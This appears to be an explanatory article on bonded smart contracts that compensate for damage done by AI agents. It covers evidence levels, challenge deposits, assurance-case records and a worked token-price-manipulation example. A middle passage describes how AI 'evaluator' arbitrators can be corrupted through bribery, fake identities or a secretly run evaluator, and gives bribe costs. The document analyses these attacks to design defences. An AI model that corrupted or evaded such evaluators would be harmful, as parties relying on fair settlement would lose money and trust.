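*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a system in which operators post a bond against damage their AI agents do to databases or other systems. Before an agent acts, its operator registers a contract that fixes what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage, which evidence counts and how much the operator will pay. The bond must cover all open claims plus the largest possible new payout. If the agent causes damage, the system repairs what it can, and the bond pays for the rest up to the contract's cap.

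In their simulations, this roughly halved the harm left uncompensated, compared with permission checks and repairs alone. An escrow company using the same payout rule did equally well, but it could refuse to pay. A shared bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight failures at once but not sixteen. One manipulated price can also trigger many claims at once, so a bond that covers several suppliers should be large enough to pay all the claims.

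The design excludes irreversible transfers, such as the return of the issuer's 500,000 dollars, so the supplier's contract has to hold the money until the objection period ends.

Whether the issuer loses its bond depends on a further fact, such as who bought the tokens, and that fact is another input. Ciliberto and colleagues say that an automatic remedy needs the same analysis as any other tool in a contract. Bindschaedler and colleagues sort the evidence into four levels:

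| Evidence | Who can check it | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public records that anyone can replay | Anyone | Pays automatically unless someone objects |
| A record signed by an outside provider | Anyone with the provider's public key | Pays automatically unless someone objects |
| A record signed by the operator's own software | The parties, if they trust the operator's key | Goes to an arbitrator |
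| The claimant's own account | An arbitrator | Follows a default rule in the contract |

The purchases in the pool are public, but the records don't show who made them. An exchange could sign a statement that an account belongs to the issuer. Without such a statement, the supplier has only its own reasoning, and an arbitrator has to decide. Strong evidence is hard to obtain even for databases. Bindschaedler and colleagues' sandbox tests produced only records signed by the operator's own software.

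Automatic payment also depends on somebody checking the claims. Someone who disputes a false claim wins the claimant's deposit, *b*, and someone who disputes a true one loses a deposit of *γb*. If checking costs *k*, a dispute pays on average only when the chance that the claim is false exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{\gamma + k/b}{1 + \gamma}$$

If both deposits are 10,000 dollars and checking a claim costs 2,000, a challenger needs at least a 60 percent chance of winning to break even. In the simulations, losses were about five times higher when nobody challenged inflated claims. The supplier has its own reason to watch for them, but it can challenge one only if its agent is running and can afford the deposit.

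The easiest part of this arrangement to corrupt is the arbitrator, an "evaluator" agent that decides whether to release money held in escrow. *SoK*, an April 2026 survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, describes how a dishonest party might bribe the evaluator, flood the selection pool with fake identities, secretly run the evaluator, or add its own evaluator just before the assignment. Another survey titled *SoK*, published in October 2026 and covering economic infrastructure for agents, shows that if an interested party picks a single evaluator with no deposit, the bribe needed is at most the evaluator's expected future income, however much money is in escrow.

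The October survey's alternative is a randomly chosen committee whose members each post a deposit of more than

$$b = \frac{g}{tq}$$

where *g* is the gain from a wrong decision, *t* is the number of false votes needed and *q* is the lowest chance that a false voter loses the deposit. Suppose five of seven members have to vote falsely and *q* is one half. To protect a bond of 2 million dollars, each member would have to deposit 800,000.

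Bribery can be profitable if adjudicators' deposits are too small. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, adjudicators whose deposits total 100,000 dollars guard the same amount. Bribing the two thirds needed for a decision then costs between about 67,000 and 80,000 dollars, depending on the size of the panel, which is less than the amount guarded. With the deposits in the prototype, bribing two of three adjudicators would have cost about 25 dollars.

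A committee's *q* depends in turn on someone detecting false votes, so the audit could go on indefinitely. It can reasonably stop where the remaining gain is small or the evidence is public.

### Recording what stays unproved

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system should behave as promised, with evidence for each condition the argument relies on. Ciliberto and colleagues label each condition by how the parties deal with it: "proof" (from stated assumptions), "assigned responsibility" (a named party promises to maintain it), "mitigation" (such as tests or monitoring) or "accepted risk".

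The supplier's record for a repaired contract might include these entries:

| Condition | Label | Evidence or response |
|---|---|---|
| The program computes the payment by the agreed formula | Proof | Machine-checked, assuming the blockchain works |
| The issuer's 400,000 dollars stay in the pool | Proof | A second contract locks them until after settlement |
| Nobody acting for the issuer trades on settlement day | Assigned responsibility | List of accounts; the issuer loses its bond |
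| Traders correct a false price within five minutes | Mitigation | Past trading data; either party may postpone |
| Other holders can sell 10.6 million tokens | Accepted risk | Estimate from public balances |
| The issuer has no private bet on the price | Accepted risk | Written denial only |

Ciliberto and colleagues also recommend recording who is responsible for each condition and what happens if the condition fails. They caution that a promise to pay for a failure doesn't replace evidence that the failure is unlikely. The supplier can't tell from the issuer's bond, for example, whether the treasurer will trade. The record also makes later changes easier to handle. If a large funder leaves the pool, the supplier can see which conditions depended on that funder's money.

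### What an audit can miss

The entries marked as accepted risks are the hardest to settle in an audit, because an auditor can't find every hidden account or private bet. Comparing cost with gain also assumes that the manipulator wants money. Zbandut and Goldstein point out that someone who wants to damage a competitor may manipulate a price at a loss.

The estimates can change by chance or by design between signing and settlement. The issuer knows which conditions the supplier checked and can arrange for them to hold on the day of the audit.

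An audit may cost too much for a small deal. A 5,000-dollar audit is 1 percent of the issuer's 500,000-dollar promise but the full value of a 5,000-dollar one. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling a claim could cost 278 dollars in network fees when fees are high, or 28 percent of a 1,000-dollar payout. At the fee level they measured on a test network, settling the same claim would cost a few cents, so the audit and the arbitrator are likely to be the larger expenses.

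Many small buyers could share one audit of a popular price source, and Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusing reviewed contract templates together with their evidence. But an approved source would attract more contracts, and each one would increase the gain from manipulating it. The audit would therefore need to set a limit on the total amount that may depend on the source. For a single small deal, it may be wiser to avoid using a market price, or to treat the promise as worth nothing when setting the fee.

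### The repaired example

Suppose the issuer and the supplier agree to these changes:

- The program uses the pool's geometric mean price over a full day on which no other known contract settles.
- It pays the supplier 50,000 dollars for each cent by which this price falls short of 0.50 dollars, up to the full 500,000 at 0.40 or below.
- The issuer and its fund lock their 400,000 dollars in the pool until after settlement.
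- The issuer gives up the administrator's key and any power to merge, create or freeze tokens until then.
- Neither side trades the token on settlement day, and each posts a bond of 125,000 dollars.
- All the money stays locked for three more days, during which either side can take a dispute over the trading ban to a randomly chosen committee.

In the bad market, the pool now keeps 700,000 dollars instead of 300,000, because the issuer can't withdraw its share. If arbitrageurs correct the price every five minutes, holding it at 0.50 all day when the true price is 0.40 would cost the issuer about 2.5 million dollars. A smaller push would still be profitable. Without the bonds, the issuer would gain the most by raising the price to about 0.408, spending 21,000 dollars to save 41,000.

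| True price (dollars) | Original contract promises | Original contract delivers | Repaired contract promises | Repaired contract delivers without bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 500,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 500,000 | 0 | 250,000 | 198,000 |
| 0.40 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 459,000 |
| 0.30 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

(These figures assume that the issuer cares only about money and expects no punishment. They leave out trading fees in the repaired contract.)

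After its trading losses, the issuer can now gain at most about 30,000 dollars from manipulation, and this maximum occurs at a true price near 0.49. With a 30 percent chance of being caught and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a bond of 125,000 dollars is just enough to deter manipulation, and the supplier receives everything in the "promises" column. The supplier could gain about as much by pushing the price down, so it posts a bond too. Each member of a seven-person committee would have to deposit 50,000 dollars instead of 800,000.

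Locking up a bond for a month costs each side about 1,000 dollars at an interest rate of 10 percent a year. If the committee reviews the settlement, an honest party also faces an expected loss of 6,250 dollars from the risk of wrongly losing the bond. The supplier also gives up most of its protection just below 0.50 dollars, although under the original contract the issuer could have removed that protection for a few hundred dollars.

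The result depends most on how quickly other traders respond. If they corrected the pool's price only every half hour, an issuer facing a true price of 0.40 would push it to about 0.458, and the supplier would get 208,000 dollars instead of 500,000. A bond of about 544,000 dollars would be needed to deter that. Before agreeing to the smaller bond, the supplier's agent should therefore measure how quickly traders corrected the pool's price during past falls.
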